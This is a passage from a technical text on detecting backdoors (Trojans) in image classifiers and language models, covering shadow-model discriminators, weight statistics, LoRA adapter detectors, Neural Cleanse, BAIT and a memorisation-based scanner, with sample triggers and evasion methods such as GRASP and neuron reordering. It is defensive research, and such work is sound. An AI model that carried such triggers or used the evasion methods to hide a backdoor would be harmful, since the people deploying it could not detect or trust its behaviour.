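| Handwritten digits, patch | 0.998 | 0.616 | 0.924 |
| Handwritten digits, overlay | 1.000 | 0.5 or less | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, patch | 0.920 | 0.640 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, overlay | 0.955 | 0.738 | 0.815 |
| Speech commands, patch | 0.999 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| Speech commands, overlay | 0.998 | 0.859 | 0.967 |
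| Electricity use, patch | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.565 |
| Electricity use, overlay | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 0.892 | 0.5 or less | 0.957 |

The jumbo version averaged 0.97. The comparison is somewhat favorable to it, because two of the older methods, including the run-time filter STRIP, were not designed to classify whole models, and the team had to adapt them. The method that did best on film reviews also needed the candidate model's training data.

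The one-class discriminator, which is trained only on clean models, gave inconsistent results. It separated the electricity models perfectly in one test but did no better than chance on digit models with an overlay trigger. Xu and colleagues did not explain the pattern. Clean models can differ from each other for many reasons, so a builder shouldn't assume that an unusual model is Trojaned. Adding even crude Trojaned examples to the training set improved detection on nearly every task.

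Those test Trojans were much like the training Trojans, but the team also tried several kinds that the jumbo distribution leaves out. For larger trigger shapes, such as a heart or a watermark, the discriminator's ROC-AUCs were between 0.97 and 1.00 on digits and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. For Trojans that shifted every class to the next one, instead of sending every input to one label, they were at least 0.986 on the three tasks where that attack worked. For two attacks that alter a finished model without poisoning its original training data, they were at least 0.93.

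The classifier did worse on unfamiliar network designs. For models that tell dogs from cats, the team trained the classifier on shadow models of five designs and tested it on a sixth. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, depending on which design was left out of training. Each figure comes from only 32 test models, and the defender had only 64 shadow models of each design, so more shadow models might have improved the results. Still, a buyer whose candidate has an unfamiliar design can expect results closer to these than to those in the table.

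### Reading the weights

If the buyer has the model file, the description of the model can come from its weights. This method, called weight analysis, doesn't require test inputs or running the model. It assumes that planting a Trojan leaves a statistical trace in the parameters, even when the Trojan doesn't change the model's ordinary answers.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built a simple version for the TrojAI programme. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, a program calculates statistics of the weights such as their minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. It also measures the shape of their distribution and the overall size of the weight matrix (its norms). Finally, it calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along different directions. A Trojan that adds one strong rule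 to a layer may produce one unusually large singular value. The team fed these features to standard classifiers such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

The results below cover seven TrojAI rounds. In the malware rounds, the candidates were models that classify files as malicious or benign. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes, so lower is better. A detector that gave every model a score of 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of 0.69.

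| Round and type of candidate | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13, object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15, natural language | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
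| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Results look excellent in five of the seven rounds, but the same approach went from 0.99 in one malware round to 0.72 in the next, so a good result on one batch of models doesn't reliably predict the result on the next, even when the models are similar. In round 18 the scores still ranked the models better than chance, but the cross-entropy was worse than that of a detector with no information because the detector assigned high confidence to some wrong answers.

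The program needed 34 hours for object detection because it extracted far more features in that round and computed singular values for many more weight matrices. Its ROC-AUC was 0.75, while another TrojAI detector reached 0.93 on the same round.

#### Larger models

When the ICSI team kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed and varied the size of the model, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. This is probably because an attacker can spread a Trojan across many tiny weight changes in a large network that together override the normal output, while in a small network a few weights have to change a lot.

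A Trojan also tends to be easier to detect when the network's intended task uses nearly all its capacity, because planting the Trojan then disturbs weights that the task depends on. An oversized network trained on an easy task has many parameters that do almost nothing, and changes to them look like noise.

The decline may not be due to model size alone, though. The models also differed in design, and a larger model yields more features, so the classifier needs more shadow models to avoid overfitting. Some of the decline may therefore come from having too few examples. The consequence for a buyer is much the same, since shadow models cost the most for large models.

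### Neurons in a different order

Raw weights have a peculiarity that makes them awkward to compare. Take a network with one hidden layer, which computes

*f*(*x*) = *W*₂ *φ*(*W*₁*x*),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weight matrices and *φ* is an activation function that acts on each hidden neuron separately. Now shuffle the hidden neurons. This reorders the rows of *W*₁, and if the columns of *W*₂ undergo the same reordering, each neuron's output still meets the weights that belong to it. With *P* as the permutation matrix that does the shuffling,

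(*W*₂*P*ᵀ) *φ*(*P**W*₁*x*) = *W*₂*P*ᵀ*P* *φ*(*W*₁*x*) = *W*₂ *φ*(*W*₁*x*).

The function is exactly the same, although almost every number in the file may have moved. Ten hidden neurons already allow 3,628,800 orderings.

Two networks trained from different random starting points will generally arrange their neurons differently. A classifier that uses the 4,017th weight as a feature would therefore compare unrelated parts of the networks. An attacker could also reorder a Trojaned model's neurons without changing its performance.

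The simplest defence is to use features that don't depend on order. The mean and maximum of a set of weights are the same in any arrangement, and a matrix's singular values don't change when its rows or columns are reordered. This is one reason so many detectors use these features.

Another TrojAI method used a model's weights as the features for logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. To handle shuffled neurons, it sorted the values within each tensor (a block of weights) from smallest to largest, so the first feature from each tensor was always its smallest weight, regardless of that weight's original position.

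When every model had started from different random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of digit classifiers, from 0.71 to 1.0 for one design trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. In a separate experiment on pictures of clothing, 20 training models were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95, and the method reached up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models.

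But sorting reduced ROC-AUC in TrojAI's round 11, from 1.0 to 0.80 for one of the three network designs and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. TrojAI's models usually began from published pretrained weights, so their neurons probably already corresponded across models, and sorting discarded useful information about each weight's position. A builder should find out how the candidate models were initialised before deciding whether to sort.

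#### Networks that ignore order

A team from the research institute SRI built the indifference to order into the discriminator. A small case shows the idea. A general function of three inputs, up to squared terms, has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the inputs and nine for their products. If the output must stay the same however the inputs are arranged, the three linear coefficients have to be equal, and the nine quadratic ones reduce to two. Four remain:

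*f*(*x*) = *a* + *b*Σ*x*ᵢ + (*c*₀ − *c*₁)Σ*x*ᵢ² + *c*₁(Σ*x*ᵢ)²

The count stays at four for any number of inputs, while an unrestricted function of *N* inputs needs *N*² + *N* + 1. The SRI team stacked layers of such sums into a deep network that can take whole weight matrices as input.

The practical results were middling. Given histograms of weights and singular values, the network scored 0.98 in a reinforcement-learning round but only 0.67 on malware classifiers for PDF files. Using the raw weights of those classifiers instead raised the score to 0.80, which suggests that the histograms had lost part of the signal. However, raw weights require a lot of memory. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights were too much for a graphics card with 24 GB, and a network of that size is tiny by current standards.

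The team also made the network ignore the order of the layers, hoping it would work on unfamiliar designs. This was a stronger assumption and may have reduced accuracy, because a layer's position can be informative.

### Subtracting the base model

Most candidates that a buyer meets today are fine-tuned versions of a known base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so two fine-tuned models have nearly everything in common. Subtracting the base leaves the part that fine-tuning added:

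Δ*W* = *W*(candidate) − *W*(base)

A Trojan planted during fine-tuning must be somewhere in the difference between the base model's weights and the fine-tuned model's weights. Fine-tuning also keeps the neurons in the same order, so they don't need to be aligned before the two models are compared.

Subtracting a reference model raised the logistic-regression method's ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round, from 0.97 to 0.99 on image classifiers and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models. It made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. In round 13, the hard object-detection round, the method stayed close to chance with or without the subtraction.

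The method cannot detect a Trojan that was already in the base model, because both models contain the same Trojan weights and the subtraction cancels them.

### Adapters for language models

Retraining a whole language model is expensive, so many people publish an adapter instead, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A LoRA leaves a weight matrix of the base model frozen and adds an update Δ*W* = *BA*, where *A* and *B* are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a LoRA of rank 16, *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

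Adapters suit weight analysis well. An adapter is already the difference from the base model, so the base weights don't need to be subtracted, and all adapters for a given base follow the same order of neurons. Training shadow adapters also takes far less compute than training shadow language models.

#### A detector with 20 features

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe an adapter with just 20 numbers. They examine one layer and take the updates to its four attention matrices, which control how the model relates each token to the others. For each update they calculate five features from its singular values *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … and its entries:

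- the largest singular value, *σ*₁;
- the overall size of the update (its Frobenius norm);
- the concentration, *E* = *σ*₁ / Σ*σ*ⱼ;
- the entropy, *H* = −Σ*π*ⱼ log *π*ⱼ, where *π*ⱼ = *σ*ⱼ / Σ*σ*ᵢ;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme.

A Trojan of the form "when this phrase appears, output that text" is a simple rule, so it should need few directions in the weights. A Trojaned update should then have most of its strength in one singular value, giving high concentration and low entropy. Fine-tuning on a varied task should spread the strength more evenly across the singular values.

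The team trained a separate logistic regression for each of three base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each base model had 400 clean adapters, trained on eight datasets, and 100 Trojaned ones. The team used a fifth of the adapters to set the threshold. If the clean and Trojaned scores in that fifth did not overlap, they set the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between them. Otherwise they used the value that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

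The detector made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new Trojaned ones for any of the three base models. No single feature could have done this on every model. Kurtosis alone had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the Llama model but 0.79 on the Gemma model, where entropy was the best feature at 0.82. For some features, the direction of the effect can also change between base models. A detector fitted to one base model must therefore be retrained before it is used on another.

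The perfect score comes from a narrow test. Every Trojaned adapter used one of two triggers, the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and both triggers appeared in training and in the test. The team also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector.

#### Attacks that the detector has not seen

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by leaving one of four kinds of attack out of each detector's training data. The triggers for these attacks included an inserted sentence, a grammatical pattern and a writing style. The data came from PADBench, a public library of 13,300 adapters.

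The study that introduced Z-PEFT compared it with two other detectors. Z-PEFT calculates 16 spectral features for every attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) in every layer and gives them to a logistic regression. PEFTGuard, an earlier system, feeds the raw updates to a neural network. The third detector, a version of the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, uses five features from a single layer.

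| Detector | Average ROC-AUC on the attack left out | Time to train | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.943 | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | 0.840 | 24 hours (the limit) | 73 minutes |
| Five-feature detector | 0.468 | 1.5 minutes | 40 seconds |

The five-feature detector was no better than chance. This doesn't show how the 20-feature version would do, since that version needs updates for all four attention matrices and PADBench supplies them for only two. But it does show that a perfect score on familiar Trojans may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. PEFTGuard was at a disadvantage because of its memory use. Each adapter took about 4 GiB in the form PEFTGuard needs, so 850 of them would have filled 3.3 TiB, and loading them one at a time allowed fewer than three passes through the data in 24 hours. The Z-PEFT features for the same 850 adapters took 164 MiB.

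Z-PEFT's ROC-AUC was 0.999 on new adapters of the kinds it was trained on. But when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a broader mixture that left out an attack called Alpaca, its ROC-AUC on that attack was only 0.635, even though the training set included a different attack on the same data.

The worst case was AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that distributes its rank unevenly over the layers. The detector separated clean AdaLoRA adapters from Trojaned ones perfectly when its training set included AdaLoRA, but its ROC-AUC on them was only 0.263 when the training set did not. This is so far below 0.5 that the ranking was largely backwards, and a gate that relied on it would have tended to block clean adapters and release Trojaned ones. The other four adapter types gave at least 0.992 when left out, so a builder who saw only those results would have had no warning of the failure. A sensible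 gate would read the adapter's type from its configuration and score only types that were in the training set.

#### Forensic evidence and vendors' tests

Some Trojans in language models are in the base weights, where there is no adapter to detach and examine. Tanveer's forensic scanner runs several separate checks for these. It compares the weights with a clean reference if there is one, looks for possible trigger tokens, measures the network's internal activity and inspects the model's output. A single check isn't enough, because in a Phi-2 model with two edited weight tensors, the spectral check flagged only one.

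The scanner can recover readable evidence, such as the text the attacker planted. A trained discriminator returns a number and no trigger, so the supplier has little to respond to and the buyer has little to verify. But in the trial on 22 models, the scanner also labeled clean models suspicious.

Commercial tests for adapters have also begun to appear. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, announced a two-stage method for finding Trojaned LoRA models before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so a buyer should ask for results on adapters that CrowdStrike did not make. As with any two-stage test, the buyer may also want to ask how the stages combine. If the gate blocks only the models that both stages flag, it will raise fewer false alarms, but a Trojaned model will pass if either stage misses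 it.

### Choices for the builder

#### Weights or queries

The choice between a query-based and a weight-based detector often depends on access to the model. A query-based detector can work through an API if the API returns probabilities and not just a final answer. Building one requires clean data for the task, and it only works on models with the same set of output classes. A weight-based detector needs the model file but no data. It is also the easier choice for language models, because their inputs are words, which a program can't adjust gradually.

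The two can also be combined. In one TrojAI experiment, the SRI team ran inputs that might contain a trigger through the candidate model, then described how each weight would have to change in response (its gradient). ROC-AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the PDF malware classifiers. On a later object-detection round it was 0.51, perhaps because the inputs failed to set off any Trojan. The gain therefore depends on having good guesses at the trigger, and finding them is a separate search problem.

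#### How many shadow models

There is no fixed number of models needed to train a discriminator, but shorter descriptions of each model require fewer examples. Xu and colleagues used 4,096 models but found that 256, half of them Trojaned, already gave good results on digits and CIFAR-10. The TrojAI rounds that tested the logistic-regression method had between 120 and 288 models each, and the 20-feature adapter detector had 500 per base model.

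The variety of training examples probably matters more than their number. In the experiments by Pitzalis and colleagues, a Z-PEFT detector trained on three attacks did about as well on a fourth as the best detector trained on any single attack, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.943 compared with 0.945. A builder can't know in advance which single attack would produce the best detector, so training on a mixture is safer. The AdaLoRA result also suggests that variety matters more. A few dozen adapters of the missing type might have helped more than thousands of further examples of the others.

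#### The cost for large models

Almost all the computing time is spent before the first candidate is tested. For digit classifiers, Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train each shadow model and two minutes to train the classifier, or roughly 14 hours in total on one graphics card. Testing a candidate then took under three milliseconds. A rival method that starts afresh on each model took 57 seconds per candidate, so MNTD would have saved time only after about 860 candidates. An organisation that reviews ten models a year may be better off with a method that requires no additional model training. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft's scanner for language models is one such method.

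The same plan is impractical for large language models trained from scratch. Even the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained for their poisoning study would be a small shadow set by the standards above. Builders therefore fine-tune a shared base model or make adapters for it. If one adapter takes an hour on one graphics card, 500 take three weeks, or about a day on 20 cards.

Building all the shadow models from one base model saves resources but limits what the discriminator can learn. Any Trojan in that base appears in both the clean and the Trojaned examples, so training does not teach the discriminator to flag it. The discriminator can still test for Trojans that a third party added to the base model. To test the base itself, the builder would need other base models for comparison, some with Trojans from pretraining and some without, and few organisations can afford to make them.

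The builder also has to plan to repeat this work, since a new base model requires a new set of shadow adapters, and a new adapter type or family of attacks may too. The builder should keep the scripts and random settings that produced each shadow model, because the next version of the discriminator will reuse most of them.

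## Searching a model for its trigger

Trigger inversion tests a model by searching for an input pattern that sets off hidden behaviour. Unlike a trained discriminator, which compares the candidate with other models, the search examines the candidate alone, so the defender doesn't need shadow models. If the search succeeds, the reviewer also gets a trigger to try out.

Searching for a trigger is hard because there are so many possible patterns. It is manageable for an image classifier with ten classes, but a language model accepts far more phrases than any program could try, so most of the recent methods narrow the options.

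### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach for image classifiers. Making a clean classifier label every road sign as a speed limit requires altering a large part of each image. In a Trojaned classifier, the attacker's sticker produces that label on any sign, so the smallest change that works is no bigger than the sticker. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest working change for every class and flags any class for which it is abnormally small.

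A candidate trigger has a mask *m* and a pattern Δ, as in MNTD's jumbo distribution. Here the mask can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, so it also sets the transparency. Applying the trigger to an image *x* gives:

*A*(*x*) = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

For each class *y*, the program then solves:

minimise over *m* and Δ: Σₓ *ℓ*(*y*, *f*(*A*(*x*))) + *λ*·‖*m*‖₁

Here *f* is the classifier, the sum runs over a set of clean images, and *ℓ* is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as *f* assigns more of the altered images to class *y*. The term ‖*m*‖₁ adds up the values in the mask, so it is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight *λ* sets how strongly the search penalizes large patches, and the program adjusts it during the search so that *f* still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to *y*. Because mask values can be fractions, the program can improve the patch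 gradually by following the classifier's gradients.

#### The outlier rule

The search produces one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of class *i*, with mask size *s*ᵢ, is:

index = |*s*ᵢ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The rule flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

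The mask sizes in this ten-class example are invented:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 96 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 78 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 104 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 92 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 84 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 98 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 14 | 76 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 93 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 86 | 4 | 0.4 |

The median size is 90 and the median distance is 6, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 6 ≈ 8.9. Class 7 is 76 below the median, which gives it an index of 76 / 8.9 ≈ 8.5, and the gate blocks the model. If class 7 had needed a mask of 82, the highest index among the masks smaller than the median would have been 1.3, for class 2, and the model would have passed.

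An ordinary standard deviation would work less well here because the tiny mask inflates it to about 25, which would put class 7 only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

The rule depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that most classes are clean. If the attacker had given six of the ten classes a trigger of size 14, the median would also be 14, and none of the six would stand out.

#### Results on six Trojaned models

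The team tested six Trojaned classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every Trojaned model had an index above 3 and every clean model had one below 2. The recovered triggers were often smaller than the attacker's:

| Model | Classes | Size of original trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
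| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four models, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the original. The last two models came from a different attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons, and their recovered patches differed from the originals in both appearance and location. Even so, every recovered trigger caused its model to assign more than 97.5% of images to the attacker's class, and the recovered triggers activated the same group of neurons as the originals. A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, but it may not look like the attacker's trigger.

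In the YouTube model, the rule flagged 23 clean classes as well as the Trojan's target class. The verdict was still correct because the model was Trojaned, but a reviewer would have had to check 24 flagged classes. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the limit, or roughly 29 of 1,283. The clean models had no such classes, so the normal distribution is a poor guide, and a builder can't calculate the gate's false positive rate from the threshold of 2.

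#### Time, and triggers of other shapes

Each class needs its own search. On the YouTube model, one search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics card, and searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut the total to 1.3 hours. For the largest face models, a full analysis could take 17 days.

K-Arm, one of the TrojAI detectors that Reese and colleagues review, saves time by switching between classes. It is more likely to pick classes whose patch is already small or is shrinking quickly, but the choice is partly random so that it can return to a class whose patch shrinks slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the target class's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round. K-Arm took 62 to 99% less time than methods that search every class in full.

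Object detectors are harder to scan because each image contains many boxes, and the trigger may affect only one type of object. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model in TrojAI's round 10, where the limit was 10 minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by first selecting the most likely pairs of original and target class, then focusing on the boxes that responded most. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for image scanners adapted to object detection.

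A search for a small patch will also miss a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a colour filter. Later methods therefore search for more than a patch. FeatureRE searches among the network's internal features as well as the pixels, and had a detection accuracy of 93% in its developers' tests. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern.

### DeepInspect and generated triggers

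Neural Cleanse needs clean images, which a buyer may not have. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate searches with a generative network that takes a class label and random noise and produces a candidate trigger for that class. To train this network without the original data, the method first reconstructs stand-in images from the candidate model, a technique known as model inversion.

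This setup resembles a generative adversarial network, except that the candidate model replaces the discriminator and stays fixed. The generator learns to make triggers that push more of the stand-in images into the requested class. Once trained, it can produce many different triggers for a class, which shows the defender the range of patterns that work. The defender again checks whether some class has unusually small triggers.

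Chen and colleagues report better detection and shorter running times than earlier work. They also used the generated triggers to repair Trojaned models.

### Why text is harder

Trigger searches on text have the same problem as MNTD's text queries. A program can't adjust a word gradually, so the gradient doesn't lead directly to a better phrase. The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is.

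Unlike a text classifier, which has a fixed list of possible answers, a language model can produce any text, so the defender doesn't know what the trigger is supposed to cause. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible outputs of seven tokens. The defender would need a separate search for each output, and the trigger would have to work on every prompt.

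In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the output together. They planted a Trojan in LLaMA2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four finished with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. Each time a method added a token to the output, it had to change the trigger without losing the tokens it had already found, and the loss kept jumping back up.

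#### Words as mixtures

For text classifiers, PICCOLO solves the gradient problem by replacing each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The list might be 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% everything else. PICCOLO converts the model's word-splitting step into matrix multiplications, so the classifier can accept these mixtures and gradients can pass through the step. It then inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the classifier gives the wrong label.

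The result is a list of likely trigger words, which may not work as a phrase. PICCOLO therefore also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of those words. If it is, PICCOLO flags the model without recovering the full trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, 1,907 of them clean, and ranked first in TrojAI rounds 6 and 7.

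The search can also get stuck on a mixture that contains a little of every word and corresponds to no real input. A related method, DBS, handles this with a temperature *T*. If *z*ᵢ is the current score of word *i*, its share of the mixture is:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If two words score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives a split of 73% to 27%, and a temperature of 0.2 gives 99% to 1%. A search that starts at a low temperature jumps between isolated words and settles on a poor one. DBS changes the temperature during the search so that it explores mixtures of words first and gradually narrows to a single word.

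### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues test for a Trojan without searching for its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on poisoned examples teaches it both that the trigger leads to the planted text and that the start of the planted text leads to the rest. Given the first word of that text, a Trojaned model will often produce the rest with no trigger in the prompt.

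The team derived a lower bound for this effect. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability, over all kinds of prompt, that the model produces token *t* of the planted text once the earlier tokens are in place. Then approximately:

*Q*(*t*) ≥ *ε*·*α*^(2*t*/*m*) / [*ε*·*α*^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1−*ε*)·(1−*β*^(1/*m*))/(*V*−1)]

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the planted text, *V* is the vocabulary size, and *ε* is the share of training examples the attacker poisoned. The probability of the whole planted text when the trigger is present is *α*, and *β* is the corresponding probability for normal answers to clean prompts. Since *V* is in the tens of thousands or more, the second term in the denominator is close to zero unless *ε* is tiny, which leaves *Q*(*t*) ≥ *α*^((*t*+1)/*m*). For *α* = 0.8 and ten tokens, the probability stays above 0.78 at every step.

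The derivation assumes that the planted text appears nowhere else in the training data. If it does appear elsewhere, the real probabilities can drop below the bound.

BAIT uses the effect as follows:

1. Take each token in the vocabulary in turn as the possible start of the planted text, and append it to 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, and calculate their entropy, which measures how spread out they are.
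3. If the entropy is low, add the most probable token. If it is moderate, try several of the top tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step. If it is high, abandon this start.
4. Continue to the end of the text, then calculate the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens chosen after the first.

The model's score is the highest Q-score of any start. In its developers' tests, BAIT flagged a model when this exceeded 0.9.

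Step 3 needs the extra care because 20 prompts are a small sample. In one Trojaned model the planted text was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With 20 prompts, the estimated probability of the next word after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". A program that always took the top token therefore produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the Trojan. With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Looking one step ahead corrects most such mistakes without the extra prompts.

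Across 153 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-search methods. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it can work through an API that returns them. The test set included three closed models from OpenAI.

BAIT requires the Trojan to have a fixed output. A Trojan that makes a model write insecure code produces different text each time, so there is no single sentence to recover. BAIT's running time also grows with the model's vocabulary. Trying several tokens at every step took over 4,000 seconds on Google's Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so BAIT does this only at certain steps, chosen by entropy.

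### What TrojAI found

Reese and colleagues list results from three teams in 17 TrojAI rounds. The table gives the range, across rounds, of the best team's result in each round.

| Type of candidate | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 2 | 1.00 |
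| Android malware detectors | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | 1 | 0.71 |
| Language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures are steadier than those for weight analysis. The ODSCAN detector did better than the ICSI team's weight statistics in the hard object-detection round. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as the models grew.

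But success depended heavily on the implementation. In the image round of February 2021, one team had a ROC-AUC of 0.93 and another had 0.61. The list also uses the term "trigger inversion" broadly. The reinforcement-learning method that the chapter describes measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to its inputs, and Reese and colleagues note that it doesn't explicitly search for a trigger.

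The perfect score on language models also comes from a narrow test. BAIT's developers used 12 models from that round, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base, and the planted outputs were fixed sentences. Elsewhere in their report, Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem, because the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional searches infeasible.

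Trigger inversion can fail when the trigger is large, varies with the input, or looks like ordinary data, or when several triggers lead to the same output. An attacker can also make the search harder. Gradient methods work partly because a Trojaned model responds to patterns close to the trigger, which gives the search a slope to follow. An attack called GRASP trains the model so that this response falls off more sharply away from the trigger, and the gradient methods then miss the Trojan.

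If the attacker splits the trigger between an image and a question about it, searching either one alone will fail. TIJO, a method that searches both together, raised the ROC-AUC for detecting such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 narrows the search by getting the model to output part of its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its tests. The scanner works in four steps.

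#### Extracting memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the team found that Trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the opening of its chat template, up to where the user's message would begin, and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce text like the messages it saw in training.

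The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as the level of randomness. In the fixed-output tests, the average share of outputs containing the original trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

An SRI team had already used memorisation to detect Trojans in TrojAI. Its score measures how much more often a model puts two pieces of text together than it would if the two appeared independently. The method reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round.

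#### Isolating suspicious substrings

The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the remaining outputs by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step. A trigger that appears in hundreds of poisoned examples should be among them.

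#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a loss:

*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γ*·*L*(attention) + *δ*·*L*(entropy) + *ζ*·*L*(divergence)]

A real trigger should give a low value on all three terms.

The first term, attention, measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger's tokens. In a Trojaned model, the trigger's tokens interact mainly with each other and almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This pattern looks like two triangles when plotted as a grid.

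The second term, entropy, measures the randomness of the output. A trigger for a fixed reply allows only one answer, whereas a request for a poem about joy allows many. The term also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also reduce randomness.

*Divergence.* The third term compares the output with what the model produces for the same prompt alone. If *b*₁ to *b*_S are the tokens of that normal answer, *p*ₜ gives the model's probabilities at step *t* when the candidate is present, and *V* is the vocabulary size, then:

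*L*(divergence) = (1 / (*S*·log *V*)) · Σₜ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

The value is very negative when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely. The scanner keeps a ranked list of the ten candidates with the lowest total loss. All this requires only forward passes through the model, with no gradients, so it takes less computation.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because Trojans in language models often respond to approximate versions of it. In most of the tests, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the Trojan about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger activated the Trojans in its experiments.

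#### Reaching a verdict

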